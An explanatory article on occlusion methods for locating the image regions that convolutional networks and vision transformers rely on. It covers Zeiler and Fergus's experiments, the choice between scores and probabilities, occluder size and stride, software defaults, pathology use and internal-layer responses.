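# Occlusion and layer responses: how early methods located the image regions a neural network relies on

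## Background: image classifiers, feature maps and the question of location

Occlusion, which some writers call "occultation", is a method for finding which part of an image a neural network relies on. An experimenter covers a patch of the image, runs the network again and records how much its output, or the activity of one of its internal layers, has changed. Repeating this with the patch in many positions gives a map of the regions that matter. In the best-known early experiment, from the 2013 paper *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and recorded a classifier's internal activity and output.

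An image classifier takes in a photograph and returns one number for each category it has learned. The type that Zeiler and Fergus studied became famous through the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had to assign photographs to 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. The winning entry came from Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is missing from the program's five best guesses, was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (That figure includes networks with extra training images from the previous year. Without them the error was 16.4%, the number that Zeiler and Fergus quote.)

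### From pixels to feature maps

One of Zeiler and Fergus's test photographs shows a Pomeranian dog with a tennis ball. Their network is a modified version of the one that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and following the photograph through it introduces most of the terms needed to describe later experiments.

A preparation step first rescales the picture, crops it to 224 by 224 pixels and subtracts from each pixel that pixel's average over the training set. Each pixel has three colour values, so the network receives 150,528 numbers.

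The first layer applies 96 filters. A filter is a small grid of learned weights, here 7 by 7 in each of the three colours, so 147 weights in all. At each position the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. It then sets any negative result to zero, a step called rectification or ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"). Leaving aside the padding at the image's edges, the activation of filter $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$ is

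$$a_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{u,v,c} w_k(u,v,c)\;x(2i+u,\,2j+v,\,c)\Big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $w_k$ holds the filter's weights, $b_k$ is a learned constant, $u$ and $v$ run over the 7 by 7 window and $c$ over the colours. The factor 2 is the stride: the filter moves two pixels at a time. Because the weights stay the same at every position, an edge in the upper left corner and an identical edge in the lower right produce the same activation at different places in the grid. That grid of activations, one per filter, is a feature map. It is still a picture of sorts, since a high value at some position means that the filter's pattern occurs at the corresponding place in the photograph.

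Max pooling then shrinks each map by keeping only the largest activation from every 3 by 3 neighbourhood. This preserves the strength of the match but loses its exact location. The next layer applies its filters to the whole stack of pooled maps, so it detects combinations of the previous layer's patterns. Zeiler and Fergus found that layer 2 responds to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, while some maps in layer 4 respond to dog faces.

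| Layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network | Feature maps or units | Grid size after any pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 maps | 55 × 55 |
| 2 | 256 maps | 13 × 13 |
| 3 | 384 maps | 13 × 13 |
| 4 | 384 maps | 13 × 13 |
| 5 | 256 maps | 6 × 6 |
| 6 and 7 | 4,096 units each | none |
| Output | one unit per class | none |

As the grids get coarser, each activation depends on a larger part of the photograph. The part that can affect a unit is its theoretical receptive field, which depends only on the filter sizes and strides. For the 2012 architecture, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) gives a receptive field of 19 by 19 pixels after the first pooling step and 195 by 195 after the last, which is most of the image.

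Layers 6 and 7 are fully connected. Each unit in layer 6 has a separate weight for every one of the 9,216 numbers (6 × 6 × 256) that layer 5 outputs, which makes about 37.7 million weights for this step. A unit in layer 6 has no spatial position, and neither does anything computed from it, including the final answer. The output therefore doesn't indicate where in the image the evidence for "Pomeranian" is, which is why locating that evidence is a research problem.

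### Class scores and probabilities

The last layer produces a class score, or logit, for each category: a raw number that can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a class $c$ with score $S_c$,

$$P_c=\frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The probability of one class therefore depends on the scores of all the others. For example, a hypothetical network with only three classes might give "Pomeranian" a score of 5, "tennis ball" 3 and "keeshond" (another dog breed) 1. The probability of "Pomeranian" is then 0.87. If a change to the image raises only the "tennis ball" score, to 5, that probability falls to 0.50, even though the "Pomeranian" score is unchanged. Conversely, if all three scores fall by 2, every probability stays the same.

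In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images to suit a chosen class by maximising the class's score rather than its probability. They chose the score because the probability can also be raised by lowering the scores of other classes, and their trials with the probability gave visually poor results. Anyone who covers part of an image must also choose whether to record the score or the probability, and the two can produce different maps.

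### Vision transformers

Some image classifiers don't use feature maps. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear projection turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a learned code for the patch's position. The network also includes an extra token, called the class token, that doesn't correspond to any patch.

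The layers then alternate between self-attention, which gives every token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. At the end, the classifier uses only the class token.

A convolutional network can combine information from opposite corners of an image only after several layers have widened the receptive fields. A vision transformer can do this in its first self-attention step, and it has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. A token deep in the transformer still corresponds to one patch of the image, but the information it holds may come mainly from other patches.

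### Why location came into question

The 2012 network had 60 million parameters and 650,000 units. According to Bau's course notes, *Salience Maps* (2024), such a model is hard to understand because the computation from input to output is long and complex, and because the inputs are pixels, which mean very little individually. In older statistical models, an input might be a patient's age or heart rate, and a simple rule connected it to the output.

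Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label, but the label does not include the object's location. If most dogs in the collection stand on lawns, a network that has learned to detect lawns will often label the dogs correctly. High accuracy on the competition's test set does little to rule this out, because the test photographs probably show dogs in similar surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus asked whether the model identifies the object's location or is "just using the surrounding context".

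For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus collected the nine image patches that activated it most strongly. The nine patches for one map in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, until a projection of the activations back to pixels showed that the map responded to the grass behind the objects. So the network contained a detector for background. This gave them a concrete reason to ask whether background affected the labels, which the observation alone could not show.

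### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The grass detector is a good test case for distinguishing three questions researchers have asked. Zeiler and Fergus addressed all three in the same paper.

To find which region changes the answer, the experimenter alters part of the image and records the class score or probability. If covering the grass does not change the score for "Pomeranian", the answer did not depend on the grass in that photograph, even if some internal unit responded strongly to it. Bau's notes call this sensitivity analysis and treat it separately from interpreting individual neurons.

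Occlusion can also locate the region that excites an internal unit, using the same covering procedure but recording the activation of one unit or feature map. A large drop in activation locates the pattern that drives the unit. It does not show how later layers use the unit's output, which may contribute to the score for "Pomeranian" with a weight near zero. Because a class score depends on many feature maps, covering a region can also change the network's answer without affecting the most active map.

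To find out what information a layer holds, regardless of where in the image it comes from, researchers usually freeze the network, train a simple classifier on the layer's activations and measure how well it performs. This classifier is now called a linear probe. If it performs well, the layer holds the information in a form that a simple classifier can use. A probe might recover the colour of the tennis ball from layer 3 even if making the ball red would not change any class score.

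Much of the trouble with early visualisations comes from answering one of these and drawing a conclusion about another.

### Forerunners in brains, observers and small networks

Neuroscientists had faced a similar problem long before with living cells, when they tried to find out which of countless shapes a given cell responded to. Tanaka (1996), in *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision*, describes recordings from area TE, a late stage of the visual pathway in the monkey brain. His group showed an anaesthetised monkey a large collection of model animals and plants to find the object that excited the cell most. They filmed that object, displayed its image on a monitor and simplified the image step by step while recording the cell's activity. They took the simplest combination of features that still produced the maximal response to be the cell's critical feature. For one cell, the procedure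 reduced a water bottle to an upright ellipse with a projection at the bottom.

A second cell preferred a model pear. Its critical feature was a rounded body with a rounded head pointing towards ten o'clock and a smooth concave neck between them. Neither the head nor the body evoked a response alone, and a square head abolished the response. Cutting the body in half reduced the response by 51%, a neck with sharp corners reduced it by 78%, and a neck with straight sides reduced it by 85%. The cell needed the parts together, in the right arrangement. Removing one part at a time would show that each part is necessary, but not that no single part is sufficient.

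Tanaka's later work also bears on the difference between a unit and a layer. Tanaka (2017), in *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex*, started from the finding that single cells responded to moderately complex features, which do not correspond to categories of object. His group then collected the responses of 674 cells to 1,084 object images, recording one or two cells at a time over several months. Across the whole population, two objects from the same category tended to evoke similar patterns, so the population carried information about category that studying single cells had not revealed.

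Rohit and Chakravarthy (2011) made an early, small-scale move from monkeys to artificial networks in *A convolutional neural network model of the neural responses of inferotemporal cortex*. They trained a small convolutional network on 12 images from Tanaka's work and picked out units in the second-to-last layer that responded distinctly to one image. When they presented a reduced version of that image, the matching unit's response fell drastically, while an untuned unit showed no such change. With only 12 training images, the result is little evidence of how networks handle new photographs, but occlusion studies would make recognisably the same measurement on internal units.

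Zhou and colleagues cite Tanaka's procedure as an inspiration for simplifying the input to a network that classifies scenes. They removed segments from a photograph one by one, each time choosing the segment whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. When they used segments that people had outlined by hand, the bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedroom images.

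Psychologists studied which parts of a picture people rely on by analysing their answers. In *Bubbles*, Gosselin and Schyns (2001) describe a technique that hides a picture except for a few small, randomly placed openings. A person then categorises what remains, for example by identifying a face. Over many trials, the experimenter works out which openings tend to go with correct answers. This is close to occlusion in reverse, with most of the image hidden and a little of it visible. The method is still in use, and Côté, Lamontagne and colleagues (2026) list it among the keywords of *The eyes are central to face detection*.

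Murray and Gold (2004) raised an objection to Gosselin and Schyns's method that also applies to machines. They argued that a law Gosselin and Schyns often used in their analysis is valid for linear observers, roughly those whose decisions rest on a weighted sum of the visible input, but does not hold in general for nonlinear ones. People are presumably nonlinear observers, and deep networks certainly are, because they repeatedly apply rectification and pooling.

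*Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps* (Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995) proposed the saliency map as a way to understand the nonlinearities in a feedforward artificial neural network, one in which signals run only from input to output. The paper focused on problems with far more input values than examples, and applied the maps to PET scans, a form of medical imaging. The term is therefore almost two decades older than the ImageNet networks that readers now tend to associate with it.

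In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2010), Baehrens and colleagues studied how to explain a classifier's decision about a single input. Simonyan and colleagues, whose saliency maps use the gradient of the class score, credit them with an earlier, similar technique for Bayesian classification. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the pixels. Covering a dog's face is a large change, so measuring the network's response requires running it again.

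## Covering parts of the image and recording the class score

Occlusion needs only one thing from a network, which is its output for a given image. An experimenter can therefore use it on a convolutional network, on a vision transformer or on a commercial product whose weights nobody outside the company can inspect. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) classes it as an "input modification" method, meaning one that changes the input and measures what happens to the output or to the intermediate layers. When the experimenter measures the output, the procedure goes like this:

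1. Run the network on the original photograph and store the score of the class of interest.
2. Choose the occluder's size, its content and its stride, which is the number of pixels it moves between positions.
3. Place the occluder in the top left corner, replace the pixels under it and run the network on the altered photograph.
4. Subtract the new score from the original score and store the difference for that position.
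5. Restore the photograph, move the occluder one stride to the right and repeat. At the end of the row, move it down one stride and start again from the left.
6. Draw the stored differences as a coloured map, usually on top of the photograph.

In symbols, let $m_p$ be a mask that equals 1 at the pixels under the occluder at position $p$ and 0 everywhere else, and let $b$ be the baseline, the content that replaces those pixels. The altered photograph and the value of the map at $p$ are

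$$x_p=(1-m_p)\odot x+m_p\odot b,\qquad D_c(p)=S_c(x)-S_c(x_p)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. $D_c(p)$ is positive where covering the photograph lowers the score for class $c$, so the pixels there supported the class. It is negative where covering them raises the score.

Some occlusion maps show the class score itself rather than its difference from the score for the uncovered image. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability of the correct class with the grey square in place, so the important regions in their maps have low values, shown in blue. MONAI, a software library for medical imaging, followed the same convention in version 0.5.0, released in 2021. Two maps of the same experiment can therefore look like negatives of each other, so it helps to check which convention a figure uses before interpreting its colours.

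*Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) also describes blacking out one superpixel at a time, where a superpixel is a small group of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Superpixels tend to follow the outlines of objects, whereas a square usually covers some of the background too.

### From occluder positions to pixel values

The procedure produces one number per position, but a picture needs one per pixel. If the stride is shorter than the occluder is wide, the covered patches overlap and most pixels belong to several of them. Captum, an attribution library for the PyTorch framework, gives each pixel the average over all the positions that covered it:

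$$A_c(i,j)=\frac{1}{|P_{ij}|}\sum_{p\in P_{ij}}D_c(p)$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the set of positions at which the occluder covers pixel $(i,j)$.

Averaging spreads the evidence out, so the size of a coloured region depends at least as much on the occluder as on the evidence. Suppose only one pixel in a long row matters, and covering it lowers the score by 1. An occluder three pixels wide, moving one pixel at a time, covers that pixel at three positions, and the score drops by 1 at each. After averaging, the pixel has the value 1, its two neighbours have 0.67 and the next two have 0.33, which makes a blob five pixels wide. An occluder of width $w$ produces a blob of width $2w-1$, so with a 45-pixel square on a 224-pixel photograph, a single important pixel would colour a region 89 pixels across.

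Edges cause a further distortion. If the vital pixel is the third from the left end of the row, the first and second pixels also receive the full value of 1, although neither has any effect, because every position that covers either of them also covers the third.

Another option is to add the values instead of averaging them. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (Valois, Niinuma and Fukui, 2023) uses a variant of occlusion that measures changes in the features just before the classifier. It adds each occluder's value to all the pixels the occluder covered, then divides the finished map by its total. A sum gives more weight to pixels that were covered more often. With a regular grid, those are the pixels away from the border. Valois and colleagues instead pick positions at random, favouring places where the gradient is large, so a pixel's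 value in their map partly reflects how often the sampling chose positions near it.

By default, MathWorks' MATLAB function *occlusionSensitivity* enlarges the coarse grid of score differences to the size of the photograph using bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves between the measured values. The resulting map looks much more detailed than the measurements behind it.

### Three photographs by Zeiler and Fergus

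Zeiler and Fergus published results for three test photographs, with the correct labels "Pomeranian", "car wheel" and "Afghan hound". From the classifier's output they drew two maps for each. One shows the probability of the correct class for every position of the grey square, and the other shows which label had the highest probability at that position. (They recorded the activity of an internal feature map at the same time.)

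In the Pomeranian photograph, the probability of the correct class drops sharply when the square covers the dog's face. The most probable label remains "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it changes to "tennis ball" when the square hides the face and leaves the ball visible.

*Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* points out that the colour at each region of the label map shows the class the network predicts when that region is hidden. The colour for "tennis ball" lies on the dog's face because "tennis ball" scored highest when the face was covered. This is easy to misread as the network classifying the face itself as a ball.

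For the second photograph, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. The other labels in the map are "racer", "cab" and "police van", all reasonable answers for a picture of a car whose wheel is hidden.

The third photograph contains several objects, including human faces, and the probability of "Afghan hound" fell when the square covered the dog. This result is less reliable than the other two because the network was unsure even with the dog in full view. The colour scale ends at about 0.25, while the scales for the other photographs reach about 0.7 and 0.9. The label map contains ten labels, including "Gordon setter", "mortarboard", "academic gown" and "ice lolly". *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* treats the confusion with "ice lolly" as a sign that something needs further investigation. That may be so, but when the leading label has a probability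 of 0.25 or less, a small shift can put another label in first place, and a label map uses the same solid colour however small the lead is.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the examples "clearly show the model is localizing the objects within the scene". They added in their closing discussion that the network is highly sensitive to local structure and "is not just using broad scene context".

The tennis ball result suggests that, for that one photograph, the label did not come from the surroundings alone. Hiding the face left nearly all of the surroundings visible, yet the network's answer changed to the name of another object in the picture.

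The claim that the network generally depends on the object goes well beyond the evidence. The figure shows three photographs, and the paper neither explains how Zeiler and Fergus chose them nor reports an average over a larger set. Even if they had drawn the three at random, three successes out of three would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with the network depending on the object in only 37% of photographs. Neither the 2013 preprint nor the 2014 conference version gives the size of the square or its stride, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly from the description.

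The design also makes context hard to detect. One square can hide most of a dog's face, but it covers only part of a lawn that fills half the photograph. If the network relied on the lawn, the map could still show almost no effect at any single position. Zeiler and Fergus had found a feature map that responds to grass, so their own network may have used such context. Their maps support a narrower claim, that in these photographs the probability of the correct class depended more on a patch containing the object than on any one patch of background of the same size. "Localising" also overstates what the network does, since it outputs no position and the experimenter finds the position by moving the square.

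Researchers can get much better statistics by covering regions in many images. Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, tested two networks that search telescope images for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or rings. Their usual test set had 5,000 simulated lenses, 5,000 elliptical galaxies, 5,000 other real sources and 500 known lenses or strong candidates. They set the pixels in certain regions to zero, recorded the score for the correct class and compared performance across the whole set. Both networks had learned from images in which the researchers had added the light of a simulated distant galaxy to a real photograph of a nearer one, and the tests showed that the networks were highly sensitive to covering that added light.

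Jacobs and colleagues also changed properties that are not tied to one part of the image. The networks were highly sensitive to colour and to the blur that the researchers had simulated in training to imitate the telescope. An occlusion map would have missed the sensitivity to blur, because blur affects the whole image. The researchers consider this sensitivity a weakness of their training sets, and it is arguably the more useful of their findings.

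### Class scores or probabilities

Zeiler and Fergus recorded probabilities, whereas the formula above uses class scores. This choice can change the sign of a region in the map. For example, suppose a network with two classes is given a photograph of a dog with a ball, and it gives "dog" a score of 3 and "ball" a score of 1.

| | Dog score | Ball score | Dog probability | Drop in dog score | Drop in dog probability |
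|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | | |
| Face covered | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Ball covered | 3 | −1 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.10 |

Covering the face removes evidence for the dog, so both the dog score and the dog probability fall. Covering the ball leaves the dog score unchanged but raises the dog probability from 0.88 to 0.98, because the ball class now scores lower and takes a smaller share of the total probability. The ball would therefore be blank in a map of scores but appear as evidence against the dog in a map of probabilities.

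Both maps are valid, but they show different things. The map of scores shows which regions contribute to the dog score, while the map of probabilities shows which regions favour "dog" over the other classes, a comparison that the ball also affects. It is therefore a mistake to read the map of probabilities as showing only the features the network associates with dogs.

Probabilities also compress large differences. Suppose the network gives the dog a score of 10, with the ball still at 1. If covering the face again lowers the dog score by 2, the dog probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.9991. This is a drop of only 0.0008, whereas the same fall in score produced a drop of 0.38 before. On a shared colour scale, the face would disappear from the second map. If the maps show probabilities, it is therefore risky to compare the strength of colours between a photograph that the network classifies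 with high confidence and one that it classifies with low confidence.

Scores have a weakness of their own. Covering a region may lower every class score equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, yet the map of scores marks the region as important. A simple way around this is to record the difference between two scores. With two classes, it equals the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{dog}}}{P_{\text{ball}}}=S_{\text{dog}}-S_{\text{ball}}$$

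In the example, this difference is 2 for the original photograph, 0 with the face covered and 4 with the ball covered. Covering the face and covering the ball now have equal and opposite effects, and any change common to both scores cancels out. With 1,000 classes, the experimenter has to choose which class to compare with "Pomeranian", and "keeshond" may well give a different map from "tennis ball".

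The label map avoids the issue because softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the top class is the same whether it is picked by score or by probability. But the map doesn't show how far that class leads the others.

Programs differ in which output they record. MathWorks advises users to choose the softmax output for classification, which gives probabilities. Captum takes the difference in whatever output the user's function returns. MONAI 0.5.0 describes its map as showing probabilities, but its code stores the network's output unchanged, so a network without a final softmax step yields a map of raw scores. A later version of MONAI has a setting that switches softmax on or off. Since a single run of the network produces scores for all the classes, it is safest to store all of them for every position. The experimenter can then draw any of these maps without running the network again.

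### How large the occluder should be

A large occluder hides several features at once. Suppose the 2 points of dog score in the example come from the nose (1.5) and the two eyes (0.25 each), and that these contributions add up. A square that just covers the nose lowers the score by 1.5, which isolates the nose's contribution. A square as large as the face lowers the score by 2 wherever it hides all three features, so the map doesn't show that the nose contributes most of those points.

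A small occluder gives finer detail but weaker effects. If the dog's face fits in a 60-by-60-pixel area, a 15-pixel square covers about 6% of that area and a 45-pixel square covers 56%. With the small square, most drops in the class score may be little larger than the change caused by placing a patch anywhere in the image. The small square can also miss redundant evidence. If the network needs only one of the dog's eyes, covering the other doesn't change the score.

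The right size for the covering square depends on the size of the region the network relies on, which is what the experimenter is trying to find out. Experimenters therefore usually try several sizes. The drops in class score from each size need a separate colour scale, because a larger square generally covers more of the image and tends to produce larger drops.

### Stride and the number of runs

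For an image $N$ pixels wide, an occluder of width $w$ and a stride of $s$, Captum's code uses

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{N-w}{s}\right\rceil+1$$

positions along each side, where the brackets mean rounding up. The total is $n^2$ runs for a square image, plus one for the original. An input of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Zeiler and Fergus's network takes, gives these numbers:

| Occluder width | Stride | Positions per side | Runs |
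|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 7 | 49 |
| 32 | 16 | 13 | 169 |
| 32 | 8 | 25 | 625 |
| 32 | 1 | 193 | 37,249 |
| 64 | 16 | 11 | 121 |
| 15 | 1 | 210 | 44,100 |

The number of runs depends mostly on the stride. Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of runs, while doubling the occluder from 32 to 64 pixels at the same stride only cuts it from 169 to 121. A shorter stride places the measurements closer together without shrinking the occluder, so neighbouring positions at stride 1 cover nearly the same pixels and produce nearly the same class score. Going from a stride of 8 to a stride of 1 multiplies the number of runs by 60 and in most cases probably reveals little more.

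Computing time hardly matters for a single photograph. On hardware that processes 1,000 images a second (a round number for illustration), 625 runs take less than a second and 44,100 take 44 seconds. The time starts to matter when someone wants statistics across many photographs, which Zeiler and Fergus's figure lacks. Their validation set had 50,000 photographs, and mapping all of them would take nearly nine hours at 625 runs each, or about 26 days at 44,100 runs each.

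Three-dimensional scans require even more occluder positions, because the occluder has to move in depth as well. A scan with 96 points along each side has 884,736 positions if the occluder is centred on every point in turn (stride 1).

Processing many altered images in one batch helps a graphics processor work efficiently. This reduces the waiting time but not the amount of computation, because the network still has to process every image. Batching also uses more memory, as MathWorks notes in its documentation.

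### Settings in current software

Several widely available programs implement the sliding occluder, and their default settings differ widely. The table includes two not yet mentioned: XAITK's *SlidingWindow*, which only generates the masks, and the occlusion function in Xplique, a library from DEEL. The last column is calculated from the settings for one image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Software | Occluder width | Stride | Content | Runs |
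|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | user chooses | 1 | zero | 44,100 for a width of 15 |
| MathWorks | 20% of the image | 10% of the image | mean of each colour channel | 81 or 121 |
| MONAI 0.5.0 (2021) | 15 | 1 | mean of the image | 50,176 for a greyscale image |
| XAITK | 50 | 20 | chosen separately | about 100 |
| Xplique | 3 | 3 | zero | about 5,500 |

On this image, MathWorks' default occluder would be 45 pixels wide and cover 225 times the area of Xplique's. Occlusion maps made with the two tools' default settings therefore come from quite different experiments. A useful report gives the occluder's size, stride and content, and the output measured.

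Some smaller design choices also affect the result. The two figures for MathWorks come from its options for handling the edges of the image. In one, the first occluder is centred on the corner of the image, and occluders at the border are cut off, so they hide less and tend to cause smaller drops. In the other, every occluder is full size and the program leaves out any that would extend past the edge, so with these settings a strip three pixels wide is never covered. Captum instead cuts off the last occluder in each direction and does not allow a stride longer than the occluder, so every pixel is covered.

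XAITK's documentation warns that coverage becomes uneven if the stride doesn't divide the width of the window. This happens with XAITK's default stride of 20 and window width of 50. Away from the border, the window covers some columns of pixels twice and others three times. Adding up the values would produce stripes, which averaging removes.

MONAI 0.5.0 treats the colour channels as a separate dimension and covers one channel at a time, so a colour photograph takes 150,528 runs, three times as many as a greyscale image of the same size. Each run removes one colour from a patch, such as red, and leaves the other two, so it does not measure the effect of hiding the whole patch. Captum lets the user set the window's depth, which must be three channels to hide all the colours together.

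In MONAI, a later attempt to save computation degraded the maps. Its developers replaced the stride with an overlap setting, the fraction of the occluder's width that neighbouring positions share, and set it to 0.25. In *Update default overlap value in occlusion_sensitivity to 0.6*, kavin2003 (2025) reported that this default produced severe grid artefacts and made the maps unusable in most cases. The project accepted the change to 0.6 in May 2025. For a 15-pixel occluder on a 224-pixel image, the new value shortens the stride from about 11 pixels to 6 and raises the number of runs from roughly 400 to 1,300. A regular lattice in a map made with the earlier default probably reflects the sampling pattern and reveals little about the network.

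### Mask size and cost in pathology

Pathologists increasingly work with digital scans of tissue slides, and a single scan can exceed a billion pixels. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, survey more than 100 studies in this field and recommend occlusion specifically for checking whether a region influences the model's prediction. Occlusion's advantage, in their view, is that it changes the region and measures the effect, whereas many quicker methods highlight regions associated with a prediction. They add that the evidence applies only to the kind of change the experimenter made.

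Innani and colleagues warn that large masks may remove several features together, while small ones can amplify noise and give unstable estimates. They advise researchers to test several mask sizes and see whether the result holds. Their advice comes from a narrative review of the literature and doesn't specify how many sizes to test or how much agreement is enough. It is still sensible, because a gland that stands out at three sizes is a better candidate for a region the network relies on than one that appears at a single size. They also recommend replacing the masked area with content that could plausibly occur in tissue, since a block of solid colour doesn't resemble anything on a real slide.

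Innani and colleagues consider occlusion feasible only for subsets of patches or representative tiles because of the computation it requires. A slide of one billion pixels contains about 20,000 tiles of 224 by 224 pixels. Mapping every tile with a 32-pixel occluder and a stride of 16 takes 3.4 million runs of the network, or nearly an hour at an illustrative speed of 1,000 images a second. That covers one patient's slide with one occluder size and one kind of occluder content. Testing three sizes at a similar stride would take close to three hours.

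To save computation, Innani and colleagues suggest efficient batching and stratified sampling, which means drawing some tiles from each type of region. Another option is to use a faster method to pick a region and then cover only that region, which takes a handful of runs. Sampling tiles and preselecting a region both leave most of the slide untested. If a model has learned to respond to a pen mark in an untested corner, the occlusion results will not show it. Innani and colleagues also recommend reporting at least one gradient-based method and one perturbation-based method (the family that includes occlusion) and describing any disagreement between them.

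## Recording how internal layers respond to the same covering

A network computes the activations of all its earlier layers before it produces a class score, so researchers can record those activations during occlusion without any extra runs. The occluder moves across the image as before, and the map shows how much an internal unit or feature map changed for each position of the occluder.

### The strongest feature map in layer 5

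Zeiler and Fergus did this for their photographs of the Pomeranian, the car wheel and the Afghan hound. They ran the network on each uncovered photograph and picked the layer 5 feature map that responded most strongly. Then they moved the grey square across the photograph and, at every position, added up the activations in that map:

$$T_k(p)=\sum_{i,j}a_k(i,j;\,x_p)$$

Here $a_k(i,j;x_p)$ is the activation of map $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$ when the square is at position $p$. The sum discards the grid positions, so the only information about location is the position of the square. If $T_k$ falls sharply when the square covers the dog's face, something in the face was activating the map.

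For two of the three photographs, the feature map and the probability of the correct class depended on different regions:

| Photograph | What excites the strongest layer 5 map | What the probability of the correct class depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | the dog's face | the dog's face |
| Car wheel | text on the car | the wheel |
| Afghan hound | faces | the dog |

Zeiler and Fergus explain the Afghan hound result by noting that the classifier "uses multiple feature maps". The later layers weight each map differently for each class. Suppose, as a simplification, that the "car wheel" score is a weighted sum of the total activity in two maps. The text map has a total of 100 and a weight of 0.01, while the wheel map has a total of 20 and a weight of 0.2. Covering the text then removes 100 units of activity and lowers the score by 1, while covering the wheel removes 20 units and lowers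 the score by 4.

A network with 1,000 classes also has feature maps that mainly help with other labels. A map that responds to faces could raise the scores for "academic gown" and "mortarboard", which both appear in the label map for the Afghan hound photograph. If so, the strongest map in layer 5 would be raising the scores of labels that compete with "Afghan hound".

Choosing the "strongest" map has its own weakness, because the scale of a feature map is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a layer 5 filter's weights and constant by 10 makes the activations in its map ten times larger. If the weights that layer 6 applies to that map are also divided by 10, every class score stays the same. These changes could move the map from the middle of the ranking to the top.

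Even the Pomeranian result, where the two maps agree, doesn't show that the label depends on the face map. Covering the face changes every feature map that responds to anything in that region, and any of them could cause the drop in probability. A more direct test would leave the photograph unchanged, set the face map's activations to zero and record the class score. Zeiler and Fergus removed whole layers, but they retrained the network each time, which tests how much depth the architecture needs.

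"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" used the layer 5 occlusion maps mainly to check its deconvnet pictures, which project an activation back to the pixels that produced it. A feature map's activity fell when the square covered the region shown in its picture. The paper took this as validation of its other pictures too, but three feature maps, each the strongest in its photograph, are limited evidence for that.

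### Masking the same part in five dogs

The 2013 preprint contains another occlusion experiment, which the conference version omits. A convolutional network has no explicit mechanism for matching the left eye of one dog with the left eye of another. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network nevertheless did something equivalent. They took five randomly drawn photographs of dogs in frontal pose and masked the same part of the face in each, for example all the left eyes. For photograph $i$ and layer $l$, they computed the change in the layer's activations,

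$$\epsilon_i^l=x_i^l-\tilde{x}_i^l$$

where $x_i^l$ is the vector of activations for the original photograph and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ the vector for the masked one. They then kept only the sign of each change and compared the signs between photographs:

$$\Delta_l=\sum_{i,j=1,\,i\neq j}^{5}\mathcal{H}\big(\mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_i^l),\,\mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\big)$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the Hamming distance, which counts the places where two lists differ. For example, the signs (+, 0, −, +) and (+, −, −, +) differ in one place. If masking the left eye raises and lowers the same activations for every dog image, $\Delta_l$ is low.

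The formula is a sum over pairs of photographs, but the preprint reports means, which appear to be the share of activations whose signs differ:

| Masked part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part of the dog | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the value for each eye is more than a third lower than for random parts. The value for the nose is about a quarter lower, but its range overlaps with the range for random parts. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the model establishes "some degree of correspondence" in layer 5. In layer 7, the differences are well within the stated ranges, and Zeiler and Fergus suggest this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

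Five photographs give only ten distinct pairs. The layer 5 result also has a simpler explanation than part matching, because layer 5 has a spatial grid. Covering the upper left of any two photographs changes mostly the same layer 5 activations, whatever the photographs show there. If the eyes were in similar places in the five frontal photographs and the random patches were in different places, the eyes would get a lower value even if the network did not match parts. Layer 7 has no grid, and the advantage of the eyes almost disappears there, which is consistent with this explanation. Masking different parts of the face at matching image positions would distinguish between the two explanations.

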